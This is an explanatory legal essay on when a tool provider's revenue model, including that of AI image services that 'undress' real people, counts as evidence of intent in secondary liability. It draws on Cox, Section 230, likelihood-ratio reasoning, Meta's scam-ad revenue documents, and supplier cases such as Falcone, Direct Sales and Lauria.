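# When a Tool Provider's Revenue Model Counts as Evidence of Complicity in Misuse

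## How a provider becomes liable for what its users do

Courts sometimes hold the seller of a tool responsible for what a buyer did with it. In deciding, they often consider how the seller makes money. American judges have faced this question in cases about video recorders, file-sharing software and guns. It now arises with artificial intelligence services that produce images, voices and conversation on request.

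Suppose an image service sells packs of credits, and customers spend one credit, worth 30 cents, on each image they generate from a picture or a description. Most customers make book covers and product shots, but some upload a photograph of a classmate and ask to see her naked. The company earns 30 cents an image either way. That price is realistic. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 websites that undress people in photographs and found a mean price of 31 cents an image on the cheapest paid plans of the 19 automated ones.

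Suppose the service sells a million images a month, and 40,000 of them are sexual images of real people who never agreed. Its books show $300,000 of income on a single line. The company would lose about $12,000 of that, the misuse revenue, if the misuse stopped. The books prove that the company wanted to earn money, but every business has this general profit motive. They don't show whether anybody at the company wanted the sexual images or even knew about them. How much that matters depends on the legal rule.

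### Secondary liability and the ladder of mental states

Secondary liability means legal responsibility for a wrong that another person committed. The customer who orders the picture is the direct wrongdoer. The provider, meaning the company or person that supplies the tool or service, comes in second, and a victim who sues it has to explain why it should answer for the customer's misuse. (Misuse covers any use that breaks the law or wrongs someone, whether or not the provider wanted it.)

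*Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes two ways a provider can be liable for its users' infringement under American copyright law. Contributory liability depends on the provider's intent. Vicarious liability applies to a defendant who profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if the defendant doesn't know about particular infringements. Courts have applied it to the owner of an entertainment venue whose performers infringed. Outside copyright, a provider can be liable for aiding and abetting. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court described the core of aiding and abetting as conscious and culpable participation in a wrongful act so as to help it succeed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor returned to that description in her separate opinion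 in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

Apart from vicarious liability, most of the argument concerns the provider's state of mind, which courts judge by what the company's officers and employees wanted and knew. The plurality in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* listed four mental states in descending order of blame: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. It defined the first three as the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes, does, as the American Law Institute noted in *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021). Wilful blindness falls between knowledge and recklessness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Court set two requirements for wilful blindness and accepted it in place of actual knowledge. The National Law Review's *Turning Blind Eye to Critical Facts Leads to Induced Infringement* contrasts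 it with recklessness and negligence, neither of which would have been enough in that case.

| Mental state | Meaning | The image service |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting the result, as an aim or as a means to an aim | The founders want customers to undress real people and advertise the service for it |
| Knowledge | Awareness that the result is happening or is practically certain, whatever one would prefer | Staff read the complaints and know that customers make such images every day |
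| Wilful blindness | Belief that the fact is highly probable, plus deliberate action to avoid confirming it | A manager suspects the worst and orders engineers to stop keeping the customers' requests |
| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Management hears that the model will undress anyone and launches it without a filter |
| Negligence | Failure to notice a risk that one should have noticed | Nobody at the company thought about it, though a careful competitor would have |

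The distinction between knowledge and intent causes the most trouble. In Cox, the U.S. Supreme Court held that mere knowledge of infringement does not establish the intent required for contributory copyright liability. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but rejected much of the reasoning. She pointed out that the common law sometimes treats people who know that a consequence is substantially certain as if they had desired it. Her example is someone who hands over a gun knowing with certainty that the recipient will use it to shoot a person.

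Sotomayor also wanted the knowledge to be specific. A company that knows only that 4% of its image service's output is abusive has general knowledge. If it catches a customer making fake nude images of classmates and then sells that customer more credits, it knows whom it is helping and with what. Her approach could allow a court to infer intent in the second case. Under the majority's copyright rule, neither case would be enough for liability unless the provider had also encouraged the wrong or sold a service with no substantial lawful use.

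### How income moves with use

The provider's revenue model, the way it charges, determines whether one more act of misuse brings in one more cent.

Under a flat subscription, the provider's revenue does not rise with each use, because the customer pays the same for one image or a thousand. Each extra image only adds to the provider's computing costs. Misuse can still increase revenue if it attracts subscribers or keeps them from leaving, but that link depends on why customers subscribe, which is hard to prove. Four of the sites that Gibson and colleagues studied sold a single plan of this general kind, at an average of $16 a month.

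The opening example uses a pay-per-use model, in which the provider's income rises by the same amount with every image, lawful or unlawful. Seven of the sites used a hybrid model, in which larger subscriptions included more credits and a bigger discount on additional ones, so heavy users paid less per image but more in total.

A provider funded by advertising charges its users nothing and earns money by showing them advertisements. The more people use its tool, for whatever purpose, the more advertisements it shows, so the provider gains from misuse to the extent that misuse adds to total use.

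The last model, charging for a particular feature, is the most revealing because the price list connects income to a kind of use. Eight of the sites reserved features for higher tiers. On one, a customer could change the clothes of the person in a photograph for free but needed the third tier to undress her. That tier also removed the watermark. Suppose the image service charged 30 cents for an ordinary picture and a dollar for an "uncensored" one. Its accounts would then show the income from each separately, but the income from uncensored pictures would still include both abuse and lawful erotica about people who do not exist.

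In practice, businesses combine these models, and free use can be part of how they sell. Eight of the 20 sites offered a "free" undressed image but blurred or stamped it so heavily that the customer had a reason to pay.

### The four jobs of profit

Lawyers cite a provider's profit for four different purposes, and a revenue figure that is strong evidence for one can be useless for another.

A provider's revenue model can be evidence of purpose, because what the provider gained can suggest what it wanted. In Grokster, the 2005 file-sharing case, a revenue model that depended on heavy use was one of several facts that pointed to an intent to promote infringement. The image service's income is weak evidence of purpose, since the company would earn the same 30 cents from a book cover.

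Profit can also be evidence of knowledge, often because somebody read a report showing where it came from. If the finance department of the image service tracks sales by feature, and one feature sells almost entirely to people who upload photographs of women they know, whoever reads the monthly figures has learned something about the customers. The report is evidence of a manager's awareness even if the manager is appalled by it and would gladly lose the money.

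Some rules make profit an element of the wrong, so a claim fails without it no matter how much the provider knew. Vicarious copyright liability, the standard American example, requires a direct financial benefit, meaning income tied to the infringement and not merely to having customers. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal appeals court threw out the vicarious claim against Cox, an internet provider, because its subscribers paid a flat monthly fee regardless of what they did online.

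Finally, profit can measure how serious the wrong was or how much the defendant must pay. Under American law, a copyright owner may claim the infringer's profits or choose statutory damages instead, which run from $750 to $30,000 for each work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The jury in Cox awarded $1 billion in statutory damages for 10,017 works, nearly $100,000 each, but higher courts undid the verdict. Because Congress set these amounts per work, even a very large award need not reflect what the provider made from the misuse.

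### Helper or maker

All of this assumes that the customer committed the wrong and the provider helped. That assumption suits a video recorder, whose owner chooses the programme that the machine copies, but it suits generative AI poorly. The customer of the image service supplies a photograph and a sentence, and the company's own model generates the naked body. If the law regards the company as the maker of the image, the company is responsible for its own act, and its revenue is not needed to prove that it meant to help someone else. Profit may still count as an element of the wrong or in setting the penalty.

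Some courts and prosecutors have treated AI providers as responsible for what their systems produce. The Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google after AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above Google's search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to Techdirt, the court classed Google as a direct infringer because the summaries were Google's own content. Chinese prosecutors charged the developers of Alien Chat, a companion app, with producing obscene material for profit.

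A legislature can also avoid the choice by making the supply of the tool an offence in itself. Minnesota came close to this in May 2026 with a law that lets the state fine companies that enable users to create nude images of real people. The fine is $500,000 per violation (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). At 31 cents each, a company would have to sell about 1.6 million images to cover one fine. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has sued to stop the law, arguing that it infringes free speech.

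In most American civil cases about online services, who made the material matters even more because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Its central sentence, which Reason quotes in full, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of material someone else supplied. If a user defames someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The protection covers only other people's content. It does not apply to federal criminal law or intellectual property claims, so it played no part in Cox.

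The dispute is over whether AI output counts as other people's content. A provider can argue that its model is a neutral instrument because the user picked the victim and asked for the picture, and the system handles every request the same way. Some courts have accepted a version of this argument for algorithms that sort or recommend posts. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer interviewed by Fortune (2025), expected courts to keep extending the protection as far as they could. The opposing argument is that the model must have contributed the harmful content, because the user never had a nude image of the classmate and no third party uploaded one. According to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, Justice Neil Gorsuch leaned this way at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, suggesting that a machine that generates poetry or polemics does more than pick and digest content.

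The second argument looks stronger for unlawful images, but the rulings do not yet establish a rule. In June, Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026) reported that courts had rejected the defence for chatbots. Two months later, *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, still treated much of the question as one that courts had yet to face. Among the cases it collects, a federal court in California let a platform keep its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. The same court refused to dismiss, under Section 230, claims that Meta's AI tools had helped to write fraudulent advertisements. It left open, as a question of fact, how much a platform can contribute before it loses protection. Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked a Senate bill that would have removed any immunity AI companies might have for their systems' output.

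Five of the 20 undressing sites sold other businesses access to their model, for resale under the buyer's own brand. This complicates liability, because a victim faces both the storefront that took the money and the company whose model generated the image, and either might say that the other made it.

### What a ruling has decided

Courts make many decisions about revenue and intent long before either side has proved anything. At the pleading stage, an American judge takes the facts in the complaint as true and asks whether they make the claim plausible. Letting the case continue means only that the revenue allegations would matter if true. A dismissal can mean different things, depending on the reason for it. The claims in Twitter v. Taamneh failed at this stage because the alleged facts, even if true, did not amount to aiding and abetting. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements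 to Ad Copy* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2026) recounts how the plaintiffs in the Meta advertising case got past Section 230 but lost because federal securities law displaced their claims. That outcome is not evidence of Meta's intent either way.

The motion to dismiss strongly affects what revenue evidence a plaintiff can get. Outsiders can see a provider's prices but seldom how much of its income comes from misuse. That figure is in internal reports, which a plaintiff can usually demand only after the complaint survives the motion. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick of Techdirt objected that the statute's real value lay in ending bad cases as early as possible. If he is right about the effect, more providers will have to disclose their internal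 revenue figures.

Interim orders need the same care. In September 2026, a federal judge let Minnesota enforce its AI nudification ban against xAI, partly because the company had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He left the constitutional dispute for later.

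A civil plaintiff must usually show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose a jury concludes from the image service's financial accounts that its managers probably knew what customers were doing. That finding would be enough to prove knowledge in a civil case, but a prosecutor with only those accounts should lose.

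## What a revenue fact can prove about intent

A revenue fact is evidence of intent only if it is more common among providers that want the misuse than among those that don't. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the fact if the provider intends the misuse, divided by its probability if the provider does not. A ratio above 1 makes intent more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged. Intent here means purpose, so a provider that knows about the misuse but only tolerates it counts as not intending it.

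### A worked example

Before examining the image service's accounts, an investigator puts the chance that the founders intend the sexual images of real people at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. (All figures here are illustrative.) To update the odds, the investigator multiplies them by the ratio for each new fact.

The first fact is that income rises with use. This is true of every company that charges per image, whatever its founders want, so the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 10%.

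Next, the investigator finds that the company sells the undressing feature separately and at a higher price. Suppose 60% of providers who intend the misuse would do this, and 5% of other providers would. The ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.05, or 12, which raises the odds of intent to 12 to 9, a chance of about 57%.

Suppose a memo then turns up in which a manager rejects a safety filter to protect income. If half of the providers that intend the misuse would produce such a memo, and a tenth of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is 5. The odds of intent rise to 60 to 9, a probability of about 87%.

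The absence of an incriminating revenue fact is also evidence against intent, though usually weaker. Had the company charged one price for everything, the ratio would have been 0.4 divided by 0.95, or 0.42, and the chance of intent would have fallen from 10% to about 4.5%. Conduct that costs the provider money can lower the chance more. Suppose that after seeing the price list, the investigator learns that the company runs an effective filter, as 10% of providers that intend the misuse and 50% of the others would. That ratio is 0.2, which lowers the chance from 57% to 21%.

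The 5% figure, the share of innocent providers who would charge extra for the same feature, is the most doubtful number. If the true share were 15%, the ratio would drop to 4 and the price list would raise the chance of guilt only to 31%. Gibson and colleagues counted the undressing sites that reserved features for higher tiers, but calculating the ratio also requires the same count for ordinary image editors.

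### Overlapping facts and the starting figure

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the facts are independent within each group, and revenue facts seldom are. A provider that has never heard of the misuse can't reject a filter to keep the income from it, so the 10% of non-intending providers who would write the memo in the example must all know about the misuse and not care. If a quarter of non-intending providers are indifferent in this way, 40% of that quarter would have to write the memo to make up the 10%.

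But the investigator has already seen the price list, and a company that prices a feature separately usually knows what people buy it for. Among non-intending providers with such a price list, perhaps three quarters are indifferent, rather than one quarter. The probability of the memo in that group is then 30%, so its likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.3, or about 1.7. The final probability of intent is 69%, which is 18 points lower than the earlier figure because that calculation counted the provider's awareness twice.

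By the same figures, the memo also does little to show whether a provider wants the misuse or merely tolerates it. Half of the intending providers would write it, but so would 40% of the indifferent ones, a ratio of only 1.25. The memo mainly distinguishes providers who know about the misuse from those who don't, which is a serious weakness under the Cox rule, where knowledge alone does not establish intent.

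The starting figure matters at least as much as the evidence:

| Starting chance of intent | After the price list | After the memo, treated as independent | After the memo, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 38% | 17% |
| 10% | 57% | 87% | 69% |
| 30% | 84% | 96% | 90% |

The price list alone would take an investigator who starts with a 30% probability of intent past the civil standard of more likely than not, but would leave one who starts at 1%, perhaps because most image companies are respectable, well short of it. If the investigator chose 30% because the price list made the company look suspicious, they have counted the price list twice.

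### Which revenue facts are strongest

The probabilities are unknown in real cases, but we can still rank revenue facts by how hard they are to explain if the provider does not want the misuse. The table starts with the weakest evidence.

| Revenue fact | Innocent explanation | What would weaken that explanation |
|---|---|---|
| General profit motive | Every business has one | Nothing; it distinguishes no one |
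| Large share of misuse revenue | Users discovered the use for themselves | Sales targets that assume the misuse will continue |
| Special pricing | The feature costs more to run, or the price is a deterrent | A mark-up far above the extra cost, with no fall in misuse |
| Feature built for the misuse | The designers had a lawful use in mind | Designers who tested it on the unlawful use |
| Safety measure refused over income | It would have driven away lawful customers too | A memo that names the misuse revenue as the reason |
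| Continued charging after specific notice | The billing system renewed the account before anyone read the complaint | A person who read the complaint and approved the next charge |

The refused safety measure ranks above special pricing, even though it had the lower ratio in the example. Its ratio was lower because the memo mentioned only "income", which could have meant income from book covers. A manager who writes that the filter would drive away customers who use the tool to undress people in images leaves much less doubt.

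In *People v. Lauria*, a 1967 case about a telephone answering service, the California court named inflated charges as one sign of a supplier's intent. The Supreme Court declined in *Grokster* to infer intent from advertising income alone. The share of revenue that comes from misuse is often unavailable, because a provider that never measures misuse has no such figure to disclose.

Continued charging belongs at the bottom of the table mainly because it removes any doubt that the provider knew about the misuse. Getting from knowledge to purpose takes a further legal step, of the kind Justice Sotomayor favoured in Cox.

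### How securities law discounts the wish for profit

The general profit motive is a long-standing issue in American securities law because nearly every executive accused of misleading investors would have liked a higher share price. The plaintiff must show scienter, an intention to deceive, manipulate or defraud. A 1995 statute also requires a private complaint to give particular facts that support a "strong inference" of that intention.

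In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that motives shared by virtually all corporate insiders, such as wanting the company to look profitable or wanting to keep the share price up to earn more pay, are not enough. A plaintiff who relies on motive has to point to a concrete and personal benefit, typically that the executives sold their own shares while the price was inflated. The court explained why in *Kalnit v. Eichler* (2001), quoting an earlier ruling that if incentive pay were enough, virtually every company whose share price fell could face a fraud suit. This is also the argument for giving such motives a ratio of 1.

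Novak also shows that a wish for good results, which counts for little by itself, can become evidence of intent when it explains why particular people left a particular problem alone. AnnTaylor, a clothing retailer, allegedly kept old stock in warehouses without marking it down, until such stock made up about a third of its inventory. According to the complaint, executives urged the defendants to end the practice, and the defendants answered that the company could not "afford" the write-down because it would "kill" the reported results. The court found that these allegations, together with the defendants' reassuring statements to investors, supported a strong inference of intent. A provider that refuses a safety measure because it would reduce income is in a similar position, except that the provider's customers commit the misuse, while the AnnTaylor defendants allegedly made the false statements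 themselves.

The U.S. Supreme Court came close to likelihood reasoning in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), a suit by shareholders of a fibre-optic equipment maker. It called the inquiry "inherently comparative" because a judge must weigh innocent explanations for the defendant's conduct against the guilty one. The complaint survives only if the inference of scienter, or intent to defraud, is cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference. This test compares the final odds after all the facts are in. If there are only two possible explanations, the guilty one must have at least a 50% chance of being true. Justice Antonin Scalia thought a tie should go to the defendant. He wrote that if someone stole a jade falcon from a room to which only A and B had access, there would be no "strong inference" that B was the thief.

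Tellabs argued that its chief executive had sold no shares during the period and so had no motive. The Court replied that personal gain may weigh heavily, but that its absence does not defeat a claim, because judges must assess the allegations together. This matches the arithmetic, in which a missing motive lowers the odds but not to zero. Assessing the facts together also protects against counting the same evidence twice, although the Court did not give that reason.

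Revenue can also be evidence of knowledge under the separate "core operations" doctrine, which holds that an issue's importance to a company suggests its executives knew about it. The Second Circuit accepted the doctrine in September 2025 in a case against Hain Celestial, a food company that had booked some sales too early. Hain Celestial's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to reverse that ruling and objects that the issue changed net sales by just 2.4%. The petition, which is the company's own advocacy, counts five federal appeals courts on each side. The doctrine has limits even in courts that accept it. The Second Circuit recalled in Novak that it had earlier refused to call a parent company reckless for failing to treat a subsidiary's extraordinary profits as a warning.

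These rules govern one kind of lawsuit, and most victims who sue a tool provider do not have to meet the "strong inference" standard. But the reasoning about which motives distinguish one defendant from another also applies to their suits.

### Duff's test of failure

Likelihood ratios help estimate whether a provider has a purpose, but they don't define what a purpose is. The philosopher R. A. Duff proposed a "test of failure" in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990). Under this test, an agent intends a result if they would consider the action at least partly a failure without it. A man who poisons his uncle to inherit has failed if the uncle survives, so he intends the death even though he only wants the money. By the same test, a man who bombs a cargo plane for the insurance, certain that the crew will die, does not intend their deaths, because his plan would still work if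 they somehow parachuted to safety and the cargo burned.

Under this test, the founders of the image service in the opening example do not intend the misuse. If every abusive customer left, the service would keep $288,000 of its $300,000 in monthly revenue, and the founders would have no reason to think their plan had failed. But if a site's founders planned from the start to live off customers who make fake nude images of classmates, the plan would fail without those customers, so the founders intend the misuse as a means to the money.

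A business can come to depend on misuse that its founder never intended, because the demand can come from customers the founder never sought. For example, a founder might build a tool for illustrators and find a year later that 80% of the income comes from people using it to make fake nudes of their acquaintances. If the misuse stopped, the company would close, and the founder would call that a failure. But the plan at launch was to sell to illustrators, and that plan did not need any misuse to succeed.

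Thin margins also make a provider dependent on misuse revenue. If the image service had fixed costs of $290,000 a month, losing the $12,000 of misuse revenue, or any other 4% of its sales, would turn a $10,000 profit into a $2,000 loss.

Applying the test to each decision separately solves this problem. Launching the tool was one decision, and approving next year's budget after reading where the money comes from is another. If the founder sets sales targets that the company can reach only if the misuse continues, and rejects a filter to meet them, the misuse has become part of the plan. The founder would probably rather earn the same money from book covers. But a hired killer would also rather be paid without killing anyone, so this preference is weak evidence against intent.

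The test can also identify intent when misuse brings in no revenue. Suppose the founders build an undressing feature, advertise it to schoolboys, and nobody buys it. They have failed by their own standard, so they intended the misuse. The share of income from misuse is therefore a poor substitute for evidence about what people at the company decided and why.

### Meta's documents on scam advertising

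Internal evidence like this rarely becomes public before a trial, but in November 2025 Reuters described a cache of documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* includes the report among the winning work.

Meta projected in late 2024 that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10.1% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate advertisements. He said the true figure was lower but did not give it. Even a rough estimate is good evidence that people inside Meta knew they had a large problem, but it is weak evidence that they wanted one, because fraudsters will try to advertise wherever billions of people can see them.

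Meta's pricing is harder to interpret. Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and it charged likely scammers below that threshold more to win advertising auctions. In the image service example, a higher price for the misuse had a ratio of 12, but here a company that wanted fewer scams might well do the same thing, since a surcharge makes fraud less profitable. Stone said this was the aim, and that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. If he is right, the surcharge is no evidence of purpose and may count against it. The surcharge is still evidence of knowledge, because Meta kept selling to advertisers its own systems had marked as probable fraudsters.

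One of them comes close to the last row of the ranking. Meta found that more than half of the advertisements from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke Meta's rules on deceptive practices. Meta kept the account and charged the company higher prices. It told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company but did not say when.

The documents on the cost of enforcement are the most damaging. According to one from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, about $135 million for the half-year. Stone answered that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. According to another document, scam advertisements with "higher legal risk" brought in $3.5 billion every six months. If the limit was real, the team could give up revenue equal to less than 4%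 of that sum, including any lost by blocking honest advertisements by mistake.

A second Reuters report, in December 2025, said that a staff member had asked whether Meta would punish the Chinese advertising agencies whose accounts had produced most of a $28 million batch of rule-breaking advertisements. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high." Stone said that the numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts. As in the AnnTaylor allegations, one person identified the problem and another gave income as the reason to leave most of it alone.

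Under Duff's test, the Meta documents fit knowing tolerance better than purpose. Meta's executives planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. A company that plans such a decline is unlikely to regard the end of the scams as a failure, although one document records a worry that abrupt cuts would upset its business projections, and 5.8% of Meta's 2024 revenue would still be about $9 billion a year. The documents may also be unrepresentative. Stone said that they gave "a selective view", and a company of Meta's size will produce some embarrassing memos even if its leaders want the scams gone. Such a memo, found among a great many, is therefore weaker evidence of intent than the same memo found in a start-up with five employees.

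After the November report, two U.S. senators urged the federal securities and consumer-protection regulators to investigate, according to Reuters. In October 2026 Rhode Island became the first state to sue; Santa Clara County in California had already done so. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, says the complaint alleges that Meta let the advertisements run because they earned substantial revenue, while telling the public that it worked hard to stop them. The state is suing under its deceptive trade practices law, so the revenue serves mainly as a motive for misleading consumers about Meta's own conduct. Stone, speaking for Meta, told Reuters that "we aggressively fight fraud and scams" because neither users nor legitimate advertisers want them.

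In another scam-advertising suit, Meta has argued that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). Meta has also relied on Section 230, and a court that dismisses a case on that ground does not have to decide what the revenue documents prove about intent. Stanciuc's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (2026) reports that Meta raised this defence in a case over investment advertisements that used real advisers' faces. The Consumer Federation of America disputes that Section 230 reaches that far, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). A federal judge in California sounded more receptive, calling Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling" at a hearing on claims by two financial professionals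 whom scammers had impersonated, according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

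## Suppliers of lawful goods who profit from crime

Meta's suspect advertisers were mostly strangers who bought space through an automated auction. American judges developed their rules on suppliers in cases about much smaller businesses, some of whose owners knew their criminal customers by name. Prosecutors in the early cases charged the supplier with conspiracy, an agreement to commit a crime. No agreement was in writing, so they had to persuade a court to infer one from the sales.

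### Sugar for illegal stills

In 1937 and 1938, about 22 illegal stills operated within fifty miles of Utica, New York. The distillers needed sugar and yeast to make alcohol, and cans to sell it in. A jury convicted five dealers in these goods of conspiring with the distillers.

In the Second Circuit case *United States v. Falcone* (1940), sugar sales rose and fell with the activity of illegal stills. A wholesale grocer named Alberico bought more than half a million pounds of sugar in the first three months of 1937, when five or six stills were running. He bought very little after officials raided the stills in April, and his purchases rose when the stills started up again in September. Joseph Falcone, a sugar dealer who supplied Alberico's firm, also did far more business while the stills were active. Much of the income from these sales was plainly misuse revenue, since it disappeared when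 the stills stopped running.

The appeals court reversed the convictions anyway. Judge Learned Hand assumed that the sellers knew where their goods were going but held that this knowledge did not make them conspirators. He reasoned that a seller who carries on a normally lawful trade joins the buyer's crime only if he promotes it and in some sense makes it "his own". Later courts cite this opinion for the idea of a "stake in the venture", an interest in the crime beyond the ordinary interest in making a sale.

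Alberico's figures are good evidence of knowledge, because a grocer whose sugar trade collapses after a police raid would almost certainly notice why. They are weaker evidence of purpose, because a grocer equally happy to sell to bakers would have had the same figures if distillers were the ones buying. The government also relied on what Alberico said when he refused a distiller credit: "I could not trust you, because your business is too risky." That suggests he knew what the business was. It also suggests that he wanted his money whether or not the still survived, which is close to the opposite of having a stake in it, although he would still have lost future orders after a raid.

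In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the reversal on a narrower ground. The distillers had conspired with one another, but the government had not proved that the sellers knew of that conspiracy, and people cannot join a conspiracy they know nothing about. The government conceded that knowingly supplying a lone distiller does not by itself make a seller his co-conspirator. The Court therefore did not have to decide what more would make a knowing seller a conspirator.

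### Morphine by post

Three years later the Court reviewed a case with a more dangerous product and a much more aggressive seller. Direct Sales, a mail-order drug company in Buffalo, New York, sold morphine to Dr John Tate, who practised in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people and illegally supplied the drug to addicts and dealers. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. In the last six months of 1939, Direct Sales sent Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which by weight was 300 to 360 times the average doctor's needs.

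In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy. The quantity proved that the company knew what Tate was doing, and its sales methods helped to prove that it meant to help him. Many competitors listed morphine in lots of no more than 100 tablets, while Direct Sales listed lots of up to 5,000 and offered discounts of 50%. In 1936 the federal Bureau of Narcotics warned the company that convicted doctors were using it as a source. About 27% of 204 convicted doctors were its customers, although the country had more than 1,350 wholesalers. (The opinion does not give the company's share of honest doctors, which one would need to calculate a likelihood ratio.)

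The company formally complied with the warning. It stopped listing the 5,000-tablet lots and stopped filling Tate's orders for more than 1,000 tablets. Then in 1939 Tate ordered 1,000 half-grain tablets and 100 quarter-grain tablets on a single form. Direct Sales sent the 1,000, advised him to reorder the quarter-grain tablets on a separate form, and, on an attached sticker printed in red, suggested he anticipate future needs and take advantage of the discounts. Three days later he ordered another 1,000.

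Tate brought Direct Sales very little revenue. He paid less than $2 per 100 half-grain tablets, so even if all 79,000 tablets he ordered between November 1937 and January 1940 came from the company, they brought in less than $1,580. The company's sales were at least $300,000 a year, so Tate accounted for at most about a quarter of 1%. Its narcotics sales to all doctors, honest or not, made up about 15% of revenue. The Court nevertheless found that the company had a stake in the venture, because it knew these profits "could come only from its encouragement of Tate's illicit operations." Even a very small stake can therefore count, provided that the money depends on the crime and the seller has worked to increase it.

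The discounts were evidence of the seller's intent because the product was morphine. A discount on sugar or tobacco brings in new lawful customers, so it is weak evidence of what the seller wants. Doctors need a limited amount of morphine for their patients, whatever the price, and the Court reasoned that mass advertising and bargain prices would mainly supply the black market. In the terms of the earlier example, a bulk discount has a likelihood ratio near 1 for sugar and a much higher one for morphine, especially after an official warning.

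Even so, the Court wrote in a footnote that someone who keeps selling restricted drugs, knowing of the buyer's unlawful use, may not be guilty of conspiracy if he does nothing to stimulate the purchases.

### A telephone answering service

Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service in California. Some of his subscribers were prostitutes, but he did nothing to encourage their trade. He told the police that he had only nine or ten of them, against 60 or 70 at a rival service, and added, "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them." He admitted he knew that one subscriber, Terry, was a prostitute because he had been her customer, and he knew that she paid for 500 calls a month. A grand jury indicted him for conspiracy to commit prostitution, but the trial judge threw out the indictment.

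In *People v. Lauria* (1967), the California Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge. It accepted that Lauria knew what his subscribers were doing, but his intent was harder to establish because there was no evidence that he had advised or encouraged them. The court reviewed earlier cases and found three ways to infer a supplier's intent from his knowledge.

| Route | Example the judges gave | Evidence against Lauria |
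|---|---|---|
| A stake in the venture, such as inflated charges | An English landlord let a room to a prostitute from 9 p.m. to 2 a.m. at a grossly inflated rent | Prosecutors offered no proof that he overcharged |
| No legitimate use for the goods or service | A wire service sold racing information that only illegal bookmakers needed | Nurses, entertainers and models also used answering services |
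| Sales out of proportion to lawful demand, or a high share of the seller's business | Direct Sales supplied Tate; an English directory lived almost entirely on prostitutes' advertisements | Prosecutors offered no evidence of an unusual volume |

The judges reasoned that a supplier who charges criminals more, sells something only they can use, or depends on their business has a "special interest" in the crime, which makes it reasonable to infer that he wants it to continue. The landlord's high rent and the morphine wholesaler's low prices both fit this reasoning, because unlawful demand explained them.

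Volume can be measured by the size of a buyer's orders or by the share of the seller's business that comes from unlawful use. Tate's orders were hundreds of times too large, but they made up a small share of the wholesaler's sales. The directory's advertisers may each have bought an ordinary amount of space, but together they provided nearly all of its business. Only the second measure resembles a provider's misuse revenue, and nobody could calculate it in Lauria's case because the opinion doesn't give the total number of subscribers, only that nine or ten were prostitutes. Terry's 500 calls a month came closest to evidence of volume, but the judges declined to infer anything from the number or timing of a woman's calls, since many lawful occupations kept irregular hours.

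The judges in Lauria's case also treated the seriousness of the crime as a reason to infer intent. The operator of an answering service who knew that kidnappers were using it to collect a ransom, or that dealers were using it to distribute heroin, might be liable on knowledge alone. So might someone who sold petrol knowing that the buyer would make firebombs. Knowledge alone was never enough for misdemeanours, the less serious offences, and Lauria was charged with furthering a misdemeanour. The judges left open whether knowledge would be enough for every felony. They thought Falcone made this doubtful for acts that are wrong mainly because a statute forbids them.

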